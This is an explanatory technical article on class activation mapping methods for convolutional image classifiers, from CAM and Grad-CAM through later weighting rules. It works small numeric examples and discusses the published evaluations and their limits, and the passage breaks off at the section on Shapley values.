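# Class activation maps: how Grad-CAM and related methods work, and why a heat map does not show which feature a network uses

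## What is a class activation map?

A class activation map is a grid of numbers that shows which parts of an image raised a classifier's score for one class. Software usually enlarges the grid to the size of the image and overlays it in colour to make a heat map. For a photograph of a hen, the bright area is typically on the bird's head. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method as class activation mapping, or CAM, and the conference version followed in 2016.

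CAM is the oldest and simplest of a family of methods that grew out of it, and a reader can check its arithmetic by hand. These methods typically take the grids of values inside one layer of the network, multiply each grid by a weight for the chosen class, and add up the results. Most differ in where the weights come from or in which layer they use. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that produce, refine or analyse such maps, leaving out the many that only apply one. The review also cautions that a heat map "is not a complete explanation of a neural network".

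### Feature maps and receptive fields

CAM applies to convolutional neural networks, whose basic part is the filter, a small grid of learned numbers. The network slides each filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Each filter produces a feature map, or channel, which is a new grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, so it responds to combinations of simpler patterns. The network also shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest on the ImageNet photograph collection, the first layer has 96 feature maps of 55×55 cells and the fifth has 256 maps of 13×13.

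Layers at different depths respond to different things. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, projected the strongest activations in each layer back to the pixels that caused them. In their network, the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects in varying poses. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, asked crowd workers to name the common theme in the 60 image segments that activated a given channel most strongly. The most common themes were colours and simple shapes in the early layers, and objects and their parts in the later ones. These results include only the channels where at least three quarters of the segments fitted the worker's label, about 60% of each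 layer, so many channels have no such clear description.

Depth also widens the receptive field, the part of the input image that can affect one cell of a feature map. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the rule for working it out backwards through the network. If a cell depends on $r_l$ neighbouring cells of layer $l$ in each direction, and layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ that move $s_l$ cells at a time, then the cell depends on

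$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

cells of the layer before. Two layers of 3×3 filters that move one cell at a time give a field 5 pixels wide; if the first filter moves two pixels at a time, the field is 7 wide. Over many layers the numbers become large: 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, two later and deeper networks. A typical input image is 224 pixels wide, so a single late cell in ResNet-50 can depend on all of it.

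Pixels near the centre of a receptive field affect the cell more than those at the edge, because they reach it by many more paths. In the 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by making about 5,000 copies of each image, covering a different 11×11 patch in each copy, and recording how much a channel's activation changed. In the last pooled layer of an AlexNet-type network, the region that mattered was about 70 pixels wide, compared with the theoretical 195. Each filter also slides over its grid in order, so the top-left cell of a late map still depends mostly on the top left of the image. Late feature maps therefore respond to recognisable parts and roughly preserve the layout of the scene, though the measurement comes from an older and shallower network than those now in use.

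A feature map's activity does not show how much the map matters for the class. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over test images and measured how it changed the network's output and the most active feature map in a late layer. When the square covered a pomeranian's face, both the map's activity and the probability of "pomeranian" fell. But in a picture of a car, the most active map responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the output was most sensitive to the wheel. To explain a decision using feature maps, we need to know how much each map counts towards the class.

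### From feature maps to a class score

A classifier ends by giving each class a number, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG computed the scores through several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every cell of every feature map, with a separate weight for each. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), one such layer in VGG-11, a small VGG network, is a matrix of 25,088 by 4,096 numbers that takes up almost 400 MB. Fully connected layers also make it hard to trace a class score back to a place in the image.

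Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, proposed global average pooling instead, which replaces each feature map with the mean of its values. Their last layer had one feature map per class, and the means went straight into softmax. They mainly wanted to prevent overfitting, where a network learns accidental details of its training images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the pooled network had an error rate of 10.41%, against 10.88% for a version with a fully connected layer and the usual remedy for overfitting. GoogLeNet, a larger network from 2014, put a single layer of weights between the means and the scores, so the number of feature maps no longer had to equal the number of classes. CAM uses this arrangement.

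### Deriving the map

Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $N$ for the number of cells in a map. Global average pooling gives one number per map:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The last layer multiplies each of these by a weight $w^c_k$, which says how much map $k$ counts towards class $c$, and adds the results. Leaving out the constant (the bias) that such a layer may also add, the class score is

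$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k F_k = \sum_k w^c_k \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Here the network adds over cells first and over maps second. The order of two finite sums makes no difference to the total, so we can exchange them:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. Its mean equals the class score, so each cell's value divided by $N$ is that cell's share of the score. Zhou and colleagues describe pooling as an average but write it as a sum, so the values in their map add up to the score. The two versions differ only by the constant factor $N$, which doesn't change the picture.

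Take a network with two feature maps of 2×2 cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The pooled value of each is 1. If the weights for some class are 3 and 1, the score is 3×1 + 1×1 = 4. The class activation map is

$$3A^1 + 1A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}12 & 2\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

and its mean is 16/4 = 4, as it should be. Three of the four points come from the top-left cell.

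A second class, with weights −1 and 3, has a score of 2. Its map has −4 in the top-left cell, 0 below it, and 6 in both cells of the right-hand column. The image and the feature maps are the same, but the bright region has moved, and the top-left cell now lowers the class's score. Zhou and colleagues show the same effect with a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

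### What the exactness depends on

The derivation works because only averaging and one layer of weights separate the feature maps from the score. If two fully connected layers were there instead, with negative values set to zero between them, the effect of one cell would depend on what the other cells contain, so there would be no fixed weight per channel to factor out of the sum. The bias matters less because it is the same for every image and isn't tied to any location. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero and found little or no effect on accuracy.

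Even where the identity holds, it has two limits. First, it applies to cells of the last layer, which are not patches of pixels. Enlarging the map to the size of the image is a convention that relies on the rough layout described above. Second, it applies to the score rather than the probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the two classes in the example were the only ones, the first would have a probability of 88%. If 10 is added to the second channel's weight for both classes, the scores become 14 and 12, and the probabilities stay the same for this and any other image. But the first class's map now has 12 in the top-left cell and 22 in each cell of the right-hand column, so its bright spot has changed. The example exaggerates the practical problem, because training usually penalises large weights, which keeps such shared additions small. Still, CAM exactly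 divides up only the score for one class, not the difference between that score and those of other classes.

A network must be rebuilt to produce class activation maps if it doesn't end with global average pooling and a single layer of weights. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters followed by this ending, and trained the networks further on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. GoogLeNet already had pooling, but they wanted a finer grid. The top-1 error, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is wrong, rose in all three networks.

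| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, rebuilt for CAM |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% |
| VGGnet | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% |

The paper reports a small drop of 1–2% in most cases, which fits the more lenient top-5 figures for VGGnet and GoogLeNet better than the figures above. Two extra convolutional layers brought AlexNet back to 44.9%. Rebuilding a network loses accuracy and takes computing time. It also creates a problem in principle, because the map describes the rebuilt network rather than the original one under study. Grad-CAM, the best-known successor, avoids this by estimating the weights from gradients.

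### Finding objects from image labels alone

Zhou and colleagues presented CAM largely as a way to locate objects. In ImageNet's localisation task, a system makes five guesses per image, each a class and a box around the object, and succeeds if any guess gets both right. Systems normally learn this from boxes people have drawn, but the CAM networks had learned only from image labels, such as "this picture contains a hen". To get a box, the researchers kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum, took the largest connected region, and drew the tightest box around it.

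With this rule, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a top-5 error of 42.9% on the test set. The figure usually quoted, 37.1%, came from a more elaborate rule that used a tight and a loose box for each of the two most probable classes and a loose box for the third. A fully supervised AlexNet, trained on drawn boxes, had an error of 34.2%. The 37.1% was a striking result for a network trained without boxes, but the comparison makes it look slightly better than it was, since AlexNet was the weaker architecture and a fully supervised GoogLeNet reached 26.7%. The researchers also kept the elaborate rule because it helped on validation images, for which they had the true boxes.

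*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) compared CAM with five later methods presented as better at locating objects. Every method was given the same small set of drawn boxes for tuning and the best threshold for its maps. CAM averaged 63.8% over three networks and three datasets, and the best of the five later methods scored 0.2 points higher. A bright blob in the centre of every image, made without a network, scored 52.3%. Much of what looks like localisation therefore comes from photographers' habit of putting the subject in the middle. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) prints the comparison using a revised measure, under which CAM has the highest average score.

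Choe and colleagues also argue that image labels alone cannot determine where the object is. If water predicts the label "duck" better than a duck's feet do, a map that correctly ranks regions by how well they predict the label will rank the water above the feet. Such a map may describe the evidence correctly even though it gives the wrong box around the duck.

CAM's best-known weakness in locating objects is that it tends to highlight only a small part, such as a bird's head. This is partly a result of the averaging. A channel that is active only in a small area has a small mean, so it needs a large weight to move the score, and that large weight produces a sharp peak in the map. Yasuki and Taki (2024), in *CAM Back Again*, found that this weakness depends heavily on the network. On a standard set of bird photographs, plain CAM drew a correct box around 73.2% of the birds with ResNet-50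 and 90.99% with RepLKNet, a newer network with very large filters. They attribute the gain to feature maps that cover the whole bird, rather than to wider receptive fields as such. Because the method was the same for both networks, a map that covers a whole object may reflect the network's channels more than the quality of the mapping technique.

### One class, one image

A class activation map is an account of one class score for one image. The weights are fixed after training, but the feature maps change with each image, so the class activation map does too. One can compute a map for any class, including those the network ranked low, so a heat map means little unless the reader knows which class it is for.

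The weights can also be used on their own to see which channels matter for a class in general. Zhou and colleagues ranked the channels by their weight for a class and looked at what activated the top ones. For the Lakeland terrier, a breed of dog, channels that respond to dogs' faces and body fur ranked high. For the living room, channels for sofas, tables and fireplaces did. The ranking contains no locations, and because it describes the class as a whole, it can't be used to explain the score of a particular photograph. If a terrier has its back to the camera, its score may come almost entirely from the fur channels, even though the face channels still rank high for the class.

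## How does Grad-CAM extend the idea to other networks?

CAM takes its channel weights from a network's last layer, so it works only if that layer acts directly on the averaged feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which finds a weight for each channel without rebuilding or retraining the network. It bases each weight on how much the class score would change if the values in that channel's feature map changed slightly.

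### The algorithm

The gradient of the class score with respect to one cell of a feature map is the rate at which the score changes as that cell's value rises and the rest of the layer stays the same. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the cell by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Software computes these gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backward through the layers, starting from the score. Training also uses backpropagation to adjust a network's weights, but Grad-CAM leaves the weights unchanged.

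To make a map, one runs the image through the network, chooses a class $c$, and backpropagates from its score $S_c$ (before softmax) to the last convolutional layer. This gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map. The channel weight is the mean of the gradients over the $N$ cells of a feature map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The map is then the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

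$$L_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

This zeroing is usually called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and the network also performs it after each filter. Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cells with weighted averages of the nearest cells. In VGG-16 the grid has 14×14 cells, so each cell corresponds to 16×16 pixels in a 224×224 image.

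The formula works for any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last one because its channels tend to respond to parts of objects while its grid still keeps the layout of the scene. In their tests on AlexNet and VGG-16, maps from earlier layers located the object progressively worse.

They justify the ReLU by saying that they are interested only in features that raise the class score, and that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. Without the ReLU, their boxes failed on 74.98% of ImageNet images instead of 59.65%. Their explanation doesn't fit this large effect well, because most ImageNet images contain only one class, as they point out. They also drew the boxes from cells above 15% of the map's maximum, which excludes negative cells with or without a ReLU. The difference may therefore come mostly from how they rescaled the maps before drawing boxes.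 Taking the largest gradient in each feature map instead of the mean made almost no difference, with an error of 59.96%.

Software usually rescales each map for display so that its brightest cell gets the same colour, which hides how strong the map was. In one of the paper's demonstrations, for example, the researchers altered a photograph of a dog and a cat in ways a person could not see, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The researchers count this as robustness to such tampering, but it also means a class can have a bright region even when the network gives it almost no probability.

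### Why a gradient can serve as a weight

In CAM, the score is a weighted sum of the averaged feature maps, so each channel has one obvious weight. With several layers after the feature maps, the score is a more complicated function of them. For a small change $\delta$ in the feature maps, though, a weighted sum still approximates it:

$$S_c(A+\delta) \approx S_c(A) + \sum_k\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,\delta^k_{ij}$$

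In networks such as VGG-16, the later layers mostly multiply by fixed weights and apply ReLUs. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. If a change to the feature maps is too small to switch any ReLU, the later layers behave like a single layer of weights, and the gradients are those weights. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore call $\alpha^c_k$ a "partial linearization" of the network after the feature maps. Averaging the gradients simplifies it further, to one number per channel, even where the gradients differ from cell to cell.

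The earlier example with two feature maps shows what this means in practice. Each had a pooled value of 1, so $F_1 = F_2 = 1$. Suppose the network now has two hidden units between these values and the score:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2F_1 - F_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(F_2 - 3F_1), \qquad S = 3h_1 + 5h_2$$

For this image $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is 0 and the score is 3. Only the first unit is active, so for nearby values the score is $6F_1 - 3F_2$. Each cell adds a quarter of its value to its feature map's mean, which makes the channel weights 6/4 = 1.5 and −3/4 = −0.75. The map is

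$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1.5A^1 - 0.75A^2\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}6 & -1.5\\ 0 & -1.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

CAM can't be applied to this network, because no single layer of weights links the feature maps to the score. Grad-CAM's channel weights also depend on the image. For an image with $F_1 = 0$ and $F_2 = 1$, only the second unit is active, and the weights become −3.75 and 1.25. The first channel now counts against the class instead of for it, which can't happen with CAM's fixed weights.

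The example also shows a limit of the approximation. Judging by the gradients for the first image, deleting the first feature map would lower the score by 6, from 3 to −3. Deleting it actually switches the second unit on and raises the score to 5. I chose the numbers to make the failure obvious, but in any network, gradients describe the effects of small changes, and deleting a whole feature map is a large change.

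### When Grad-CAM and CAM agree

If the network does end in global average pooling and one layer of weights, Grad-CAM gives back CAM's map apart from a constant and the negative cells. In the formula for such a network's class score, each cell appears once, multiplied by $w^c_k/N$, so that is its gradient. All cells of a feature map have the same gradient, and averaging leaves it unchanged:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k}{N}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}M_c(i,j)$$

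The first class in the original example had weights of 3 and 1. With four cells per map, Grad-CAM's weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and its map is

$$0.75A^1 + 0.25A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

which is CAM's map divided by four. The cells now add up to the score of 4, instead of averaging to it. After rescaling for display, the two heat maps are identical.

For the second class, with weights of −1 and 3, the weighted sum is −1 in the top-left cell and 1.5 in both right-hand cells. The ReLU changes the −1 to zero. The cells then add up to 3, but the score is 2, so the map no longer divides up the score exactly. A short workshop version of *Grad-CAM* therefore describes the method as a generalisation of CAM "other than the ReLU".

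On the same network, Grad-CAM and CAM produce the same map if no cell is negative. So when the paper compares Grad-CAM on an ordinary VGG-16 with CAM on a rebuilt one, it is largely comparing the two networks.

### Regions that count against a class

The cells that the ReLU removes can be informative too. To show them, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of every gradient and leave the other steps alone:

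$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}-\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

For the second class above, the weights become 0.25 and −0.75, so the top-left cell has a value of 1 and the others are zero. In general, the ordinary map and the negated map are the positive and negative parts of the same weighted sum.

The researchers call the result a counterfactual explanation and say that removing the contents of the highlighted regions would make the network more confident in the class. They illustrate this with the photograph of the cat and the dog but don't measure whether the removal has this effect. The claim depends on the same approximation as the channel weights, so someone would need to check it by covering the regions and running the network again.

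### Captions and answers to questions

Grad-CAM can start from any number that the network computes from the feature maps, not just a class score, provided the number has a gradient. For example, it could start from the difference between two class scores. This would avoid the problem CAM has when the same amount is added to a channel's weight for every class, because that amount cancels in the difference.

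Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a captioning model called neuraltalk2, in which VGG-16 processes the image and a second network produces a sentence word by word. They started from the log probability that the model gave the whole caption. In one picture, the map covered the pizza and the man mentioned in the caption but left out a nearby woman whom the caption didn't mention.

To measure this systematically, Selvaraju and colleagues took captions from DenseCap, a system that draws boxes in an image and describes the contents of each one. They computed neuraltalk2's Grad-CAM map for each description and divided the map's mean value inside the box by its mean value outside. A uniform map would score 1.0, and Grad-CAM scored 3.27. The maps therefore highlight the regions the text describes, even though neuraltalk2 was trained without boxes.

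Maps for single words did less well. In the journal version's test of a different captioning model on 1,000 images, the brightest point of a word's map fell on the right kind of object 30.0% of the time. This figure is hard to judge because the paper gives no baseline. A captioning model also predicts each word partly from the words before it, so the image may contribute little to some words.

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question and typically picks one of 1,000 answers. Each answer has a score, so Grad-CAM can produce a map for an answer as it does for a class. When a model was asked the colour of a fire hydrant in a picture, the map for "red" covered the red lower part, the map for "yellow" the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" the whole hydrant.

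The researchers also compared the maps for one such model with records of where people looked to answer 1,374 questions. The rank correlation was 0.136, which is weak but better than chance. On this scale, 1 means two maps rank the regions in the same order of importance, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The low figure needn't count against Grad-CAM, since the model may have used different regions from the ones people did.

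### How well the maps locate objects

The paper's first test was the ImageNet localisation task that Zhou and colleagues had used to test CAM. The comparison included a method based on the gradients of the score with respect to the pixels, and contrastive marginal winning probability (c-MWP), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues described in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). c-MWP gives the chosen class a total of 1 and passes it back through the layers. At each unit, it divides the amount among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their activity times their connection weight, and ignores negative weights. It then subtracts a second map, made for an artificial "not this class" output.

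| Method, on VGG-16 | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM (rebuilt network) | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |

Grad-CAM clearly beat the two methods that used the same network. Compared with CAM, it was slightly better on one measure and slightly worse on the other. Its small lead in the top-1 column comes from better classification, because Grad-CAM left the classifier's accuracy intact. Among the images the network classified correctly, Grad-CAM's box was correct for about 62% and CAM's for about 64%.

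Zhang and colleagues introduced a less demanding test called the pointing game. The tester chooses a class that is in the image and checks whether the map's brightest point lies on an object of that class. The score is the share of hits. Because this never tests a map for an absent class, Selvaraju and colleagues changed the game to use maps for the network's five most probable classes. A method could reject a class if its map's maximum fell below a threshold, and rejecting an absent class counted as a hit.

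Under these rules, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%, using a GoogLeNet trained further on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each score depends both on whether the method puts its peak in the right place and on whether the peak is low when the object is missing. A low peak may be harder for c-MWP to produce, because it starts from the same total whatever the class score. Grad-CAM's ten-point lead therefore doesn't show that it locates objects more accurately.

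The third test used the maps as training material. In *Seed, Expand and Constrain*, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) trained a network to label every pixel of an image, using training images labeled only with the objects present. They used CAM to choose a few seed locations for each object. Their training procedure pushed the network's pixel labels to match the seeds, expand from them to a reasonable size, and follow the visible edges in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the CAM seeds with Grad-CAM seeds from a standard VGG-16 and evaluated the result on PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 kinds of object plus background.

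The score rose from 44.6 to 49.6 on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. This shows that Grad-CAM maps made better seeds in this system, which is useful to anyone who wants to avoid outlining objects by hand. The result is weak evidence about whether the maps explain the classifier, because the later training steps reshape the regions and the two sets of seeds came from different networks. In one picture the system labelled people's faces but missed their clothes, and in another it missed the thin frames of bicycles, which the researchers attributed to the coarse grid.

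### Comparison with covering parts of the image

A map can locate the object and still misrepresent what the network relied on. To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with occlusion maps. They made the occlusion maps by covering one patch of the image at a time, as Zeiler and Fergus had, and recording how much the class score fell. They then computed the rank correlation between the two kinds of map for 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007.

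The average correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP and 0.208 for CAM. Guided Backpropagation, which produces fine-grained pixel maps, scored 0.168, and multiplying its map by Grad-CAM's raised the correlation to 0.261. The researchers conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than the earlier methods.

The ranking supports them, but a correlation of 0.254 is low, so on a typical image Grad-CAM and the occlusion maps agree only loosely about which regions matter most. Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps themselves, which change with patch size and depend on how the network responds to pictures with a blank square in them. For a visual question answering model, Selvaraju and colleagues found a much higher correlation of 0.60, against 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation. Faithfulness evidently varies with the model and the task, so a good result on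 one network is weak evidence about another.

### Why it became the default

Practical advantages probably explain most of Grad-CAM's popularity. It works on networks that are already trained, and it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image, whereas an occlusion map needs a separate run for every patch. Standard software already computes gradients, so the method is easy to program, and the researchers released their code and an online demonstration with the paper. The paper also showed how the method could be useful, including a case where the maps exposed gender bias in a classifier of doctors and nurses, and a study in which people used a sharpened version to judge which of two networks was more reliable.

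Grad-CAM remains prominent. One online index lists 20,561 citations for the 2017 paper by Selvaraju and colleagues, and in March 2026 the ranking service Paper Digest placed it third among the most influential papers from the 2017 International Conference on Computer Vision. The citation count includes papers that criticise the method or try to replace it. Many proposed replacements keep the weighted sum and change only the weights.

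## How do later methods choose the weights?

Most of Grad-CAM's successors keep its formula:

$$L_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

For a given image and layer, the feature maps are fixed, so methods that use the formula can differ only in the channel weights $\alpha^c_k$. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, write out the main rules for choosing these weights in a common notation. Some rules compute the weights from gradients, as Grad-CAM does, while others run the network again with a channel changed or removed. A few methods, including HiResCAM and LayerCAM, don't fit the formula because they give every cell its own weight.

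### Adjusting the gradients

Grad-CAM's weight is a plain average over the whole feature map. If a photograph contains several dogs and one of them activates only a few cells of one map, the average may give that map little weight, and the dog may be missing from the heat map. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, proposed a weighted sum that also ignores negative gradients. Write $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the class score with respect to one cell. In most software, the rule amounts to

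$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} u^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}), \qquad u^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

with $u^k_{ij}$ set to zero where the gradient is zero. This takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as Grad-CAM.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found several errors in the derivation of the formula for $u$. The derivation requires the weighted sum of the pooled feature maps to equal the class score. This gives one equation per class but an unknown $u$ for every cell of every map, about 100,000 in the last layer of VGG-16, so there are infinitely many solutions. To pick one, the derivation differentiates the equation while treating the $u$ values as constants, although they depend on the feature maps. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $ux = x^2$ by differentiating both sides to get $u = 2x$,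 when the answer is $u = x$. The derivation also replaces the class score $S$ with $e^S$, but using $e^{2S}$ would be just as legitimate and would give different weights.

A formula with a faulty derivation can still work, so Lerma and Lucas also looked at the values it produces. For one image in VGG-16, most values of $u$ lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and values also clustered around one half across 10,000 images. If $u$ is always one half, the weight is half the sum of the positive gradients, and rescaling the map removes the factor of one half. The method is then the same as Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before averaging, which they call Grad-CAM⁺. The exceptions are hard to defend, because $u$ can become extremely large in either direction when the denominator is close to zero. The extremes over the 10,000 images were about −1.4 million and 560,000.

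They then multiplied each image by its heat map, which darkens the regions where the map has low values, and measured the probability VGG-16 still gave to the right class. They used 4,219 images for which that probability was originally above 0.5. On average, the probability after darkening was 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high with Grad-CAM⁺. When they computed the maps from gradients of the probability instead of the score, the ratios were 1.27 and 1.25. Most of the improvement therefore comes from dropping negative gradients. Chattopadhay and colleagues had also found that their method did worse than Grad-CAM when they let negative gradients back in.

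If negative gradients are dropped, a channel that counts against the class can no longer dim the regions where it is active. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, argues that Grad-CAM++ and similar rules rest on a confusion between locating objects and explaining the decision. Cai's example is a photograph of a dog and a cat, with maps for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid and the class the network ranked least likely. A good map for the orchid should not highlight the animals. Lerma and Lucas also found software that sets negative gradients to zero but still labels the method Grad-CAM, so two programs can give different maps under the same name.

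XGrad-CAM changes the average in a different way, by giving more weight to cells where the feature map is active:

$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}\; g^k_{ij}$$

Suppose a feature map has four cells, only one of them is active, and the gradient is 0.8 there and zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the feature map a weight of 0.2, and XGrad-CAM gives it 0.8. If the active cell has a value of 4, the feature map contributes 3.2 to XGrad-CAM's heat map, which is also the gradient-based estimate of how much the score would drop if the feature map were deleted. XGrad-CAM's rule comes from requiring that each feature map's total in the heat map match the effect of removing it, and that the totals of all feature maps add up to the score.

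XGrad-CAM takes no more computation than Grad-CAM, but it uses gradients to predict the effect of a large change, and those predictions are often wrong. It also produces the same map as Grad-CAM when the gradients are equal across each feature map. This happens in any network that ends in global average pooling and one layer of weights, so Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) left XGrad-CAM out of their ResNet tests in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*.

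### Testing each channel

A channel that matters can still have a gradient close to zero, for instance when it has already pushed later units to a level where a bit more activity makes no difference. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid gradients by running experiments on the network.

Score-CAM turns each feature map into a mask. It enlarges the map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and runs the network on the result. If $H^k$ is the mask and $x$ the image, the weights are

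$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad s_k = S_c(x\odot H^k)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The published rule also subtracts the score of a baseline image from each $s_k$, but the same amount comes off every channel, so it cancels.

Score-CAM needs a full forward pass for each channel, or 512 for VGG-16. Cai reports that it took over 32 hours to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM. The exponential also distorts the results, because a channel whose masked image scores 5 points higher than another's gets about 148 times its weight, and no channel can have a negative weight, even if it lowers the class score. The network was also not trained on half-darkened photographs, so its response to them may not reflect how it uses the channel in the original image.

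Ablation-CAM leaves the image alone and sets one feature map at a time to zero. If the score is $S_c$ with all maps present and $S_c^{(-k)}$ without map $k$, the weight is

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(-k)}}{S_c}$$

This again takes one run per channel, but only through the layers after the feature maps. The division is the same for every channel, so it normally doesn't affect the picture, but it reverses the sign of every weight if the class score is negative.

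A more serious weakness is that the rule removes channels only one at a time. If two channels detect the same thing and either one is enough, removing one barely changes the score, so both get little weight. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the score is 3 with both feature maps present, 5 without the first and 6 without the second. Both weights are therefore negative and the heat map is blank, even though the score would be 0 with neither map present.

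### Optimised weights and weights without a class

Opti-CAM searches for the weights that give the best mask. It starts with some set of positive weights that add up to 1, computes the weighted sum of the feature maps, enlarges and rescales it, and multiplies the image by it. It then adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to make the masked image's class score as high as possible:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; S_c\Big(x\odot s\big(\textstyle\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)\Big)$$

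Here $s$ stands for the enlarging and rescaling. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, and the result depends on the number and size of the steps. Unlike Score-CAM, Opti-CAM tests the channels together, so it can find combinations. But it finds the mask that makes the network most confident, and that mask may not match how the network reached its original score.

Eigen-CAM chooses its weights without using the class. It treats the layer as a table with one row per cell and one column per channel, and takes the table's first principal component, the strongest pattern the channels share. The weights are those that make the sum of the map's squared values as large as possible, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The method needs only one forward pass and no access to the class scores.

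Eigen-CAM's drawback is that it produces the same heat map for every class. In the original example, the first feature map has a 4 in the top-left cell and the second has two 2s on the right. The squares add up to 16 for the first map and 8 for the second, so Eigen-CAM gives the first map all the weight and highlights the top-left cell, even though this cell lowers the score for one of the two classes. Eigen-CAM shows where the layer is most active, so the name "class activation map" doesn't fit the result well.

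### Shapley values

Ablation-CAM measures what a channel adds when all the others are already present. A fairer measure would also ask what it adds when some of them are missing. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this. Players join a game one by one in random order, and each player's value is the average amount by which the payoff changes when that player joins:

$$\phi_k = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,U(P_k\cup\{k\}) - U(P_k)\,\big]$$

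where $\pi$ is the order, $P_k$ is the set of players who joined before $k$, and $U$ is the payoff. The values add up to the whole payoff, and a player who never changes it gets zero.

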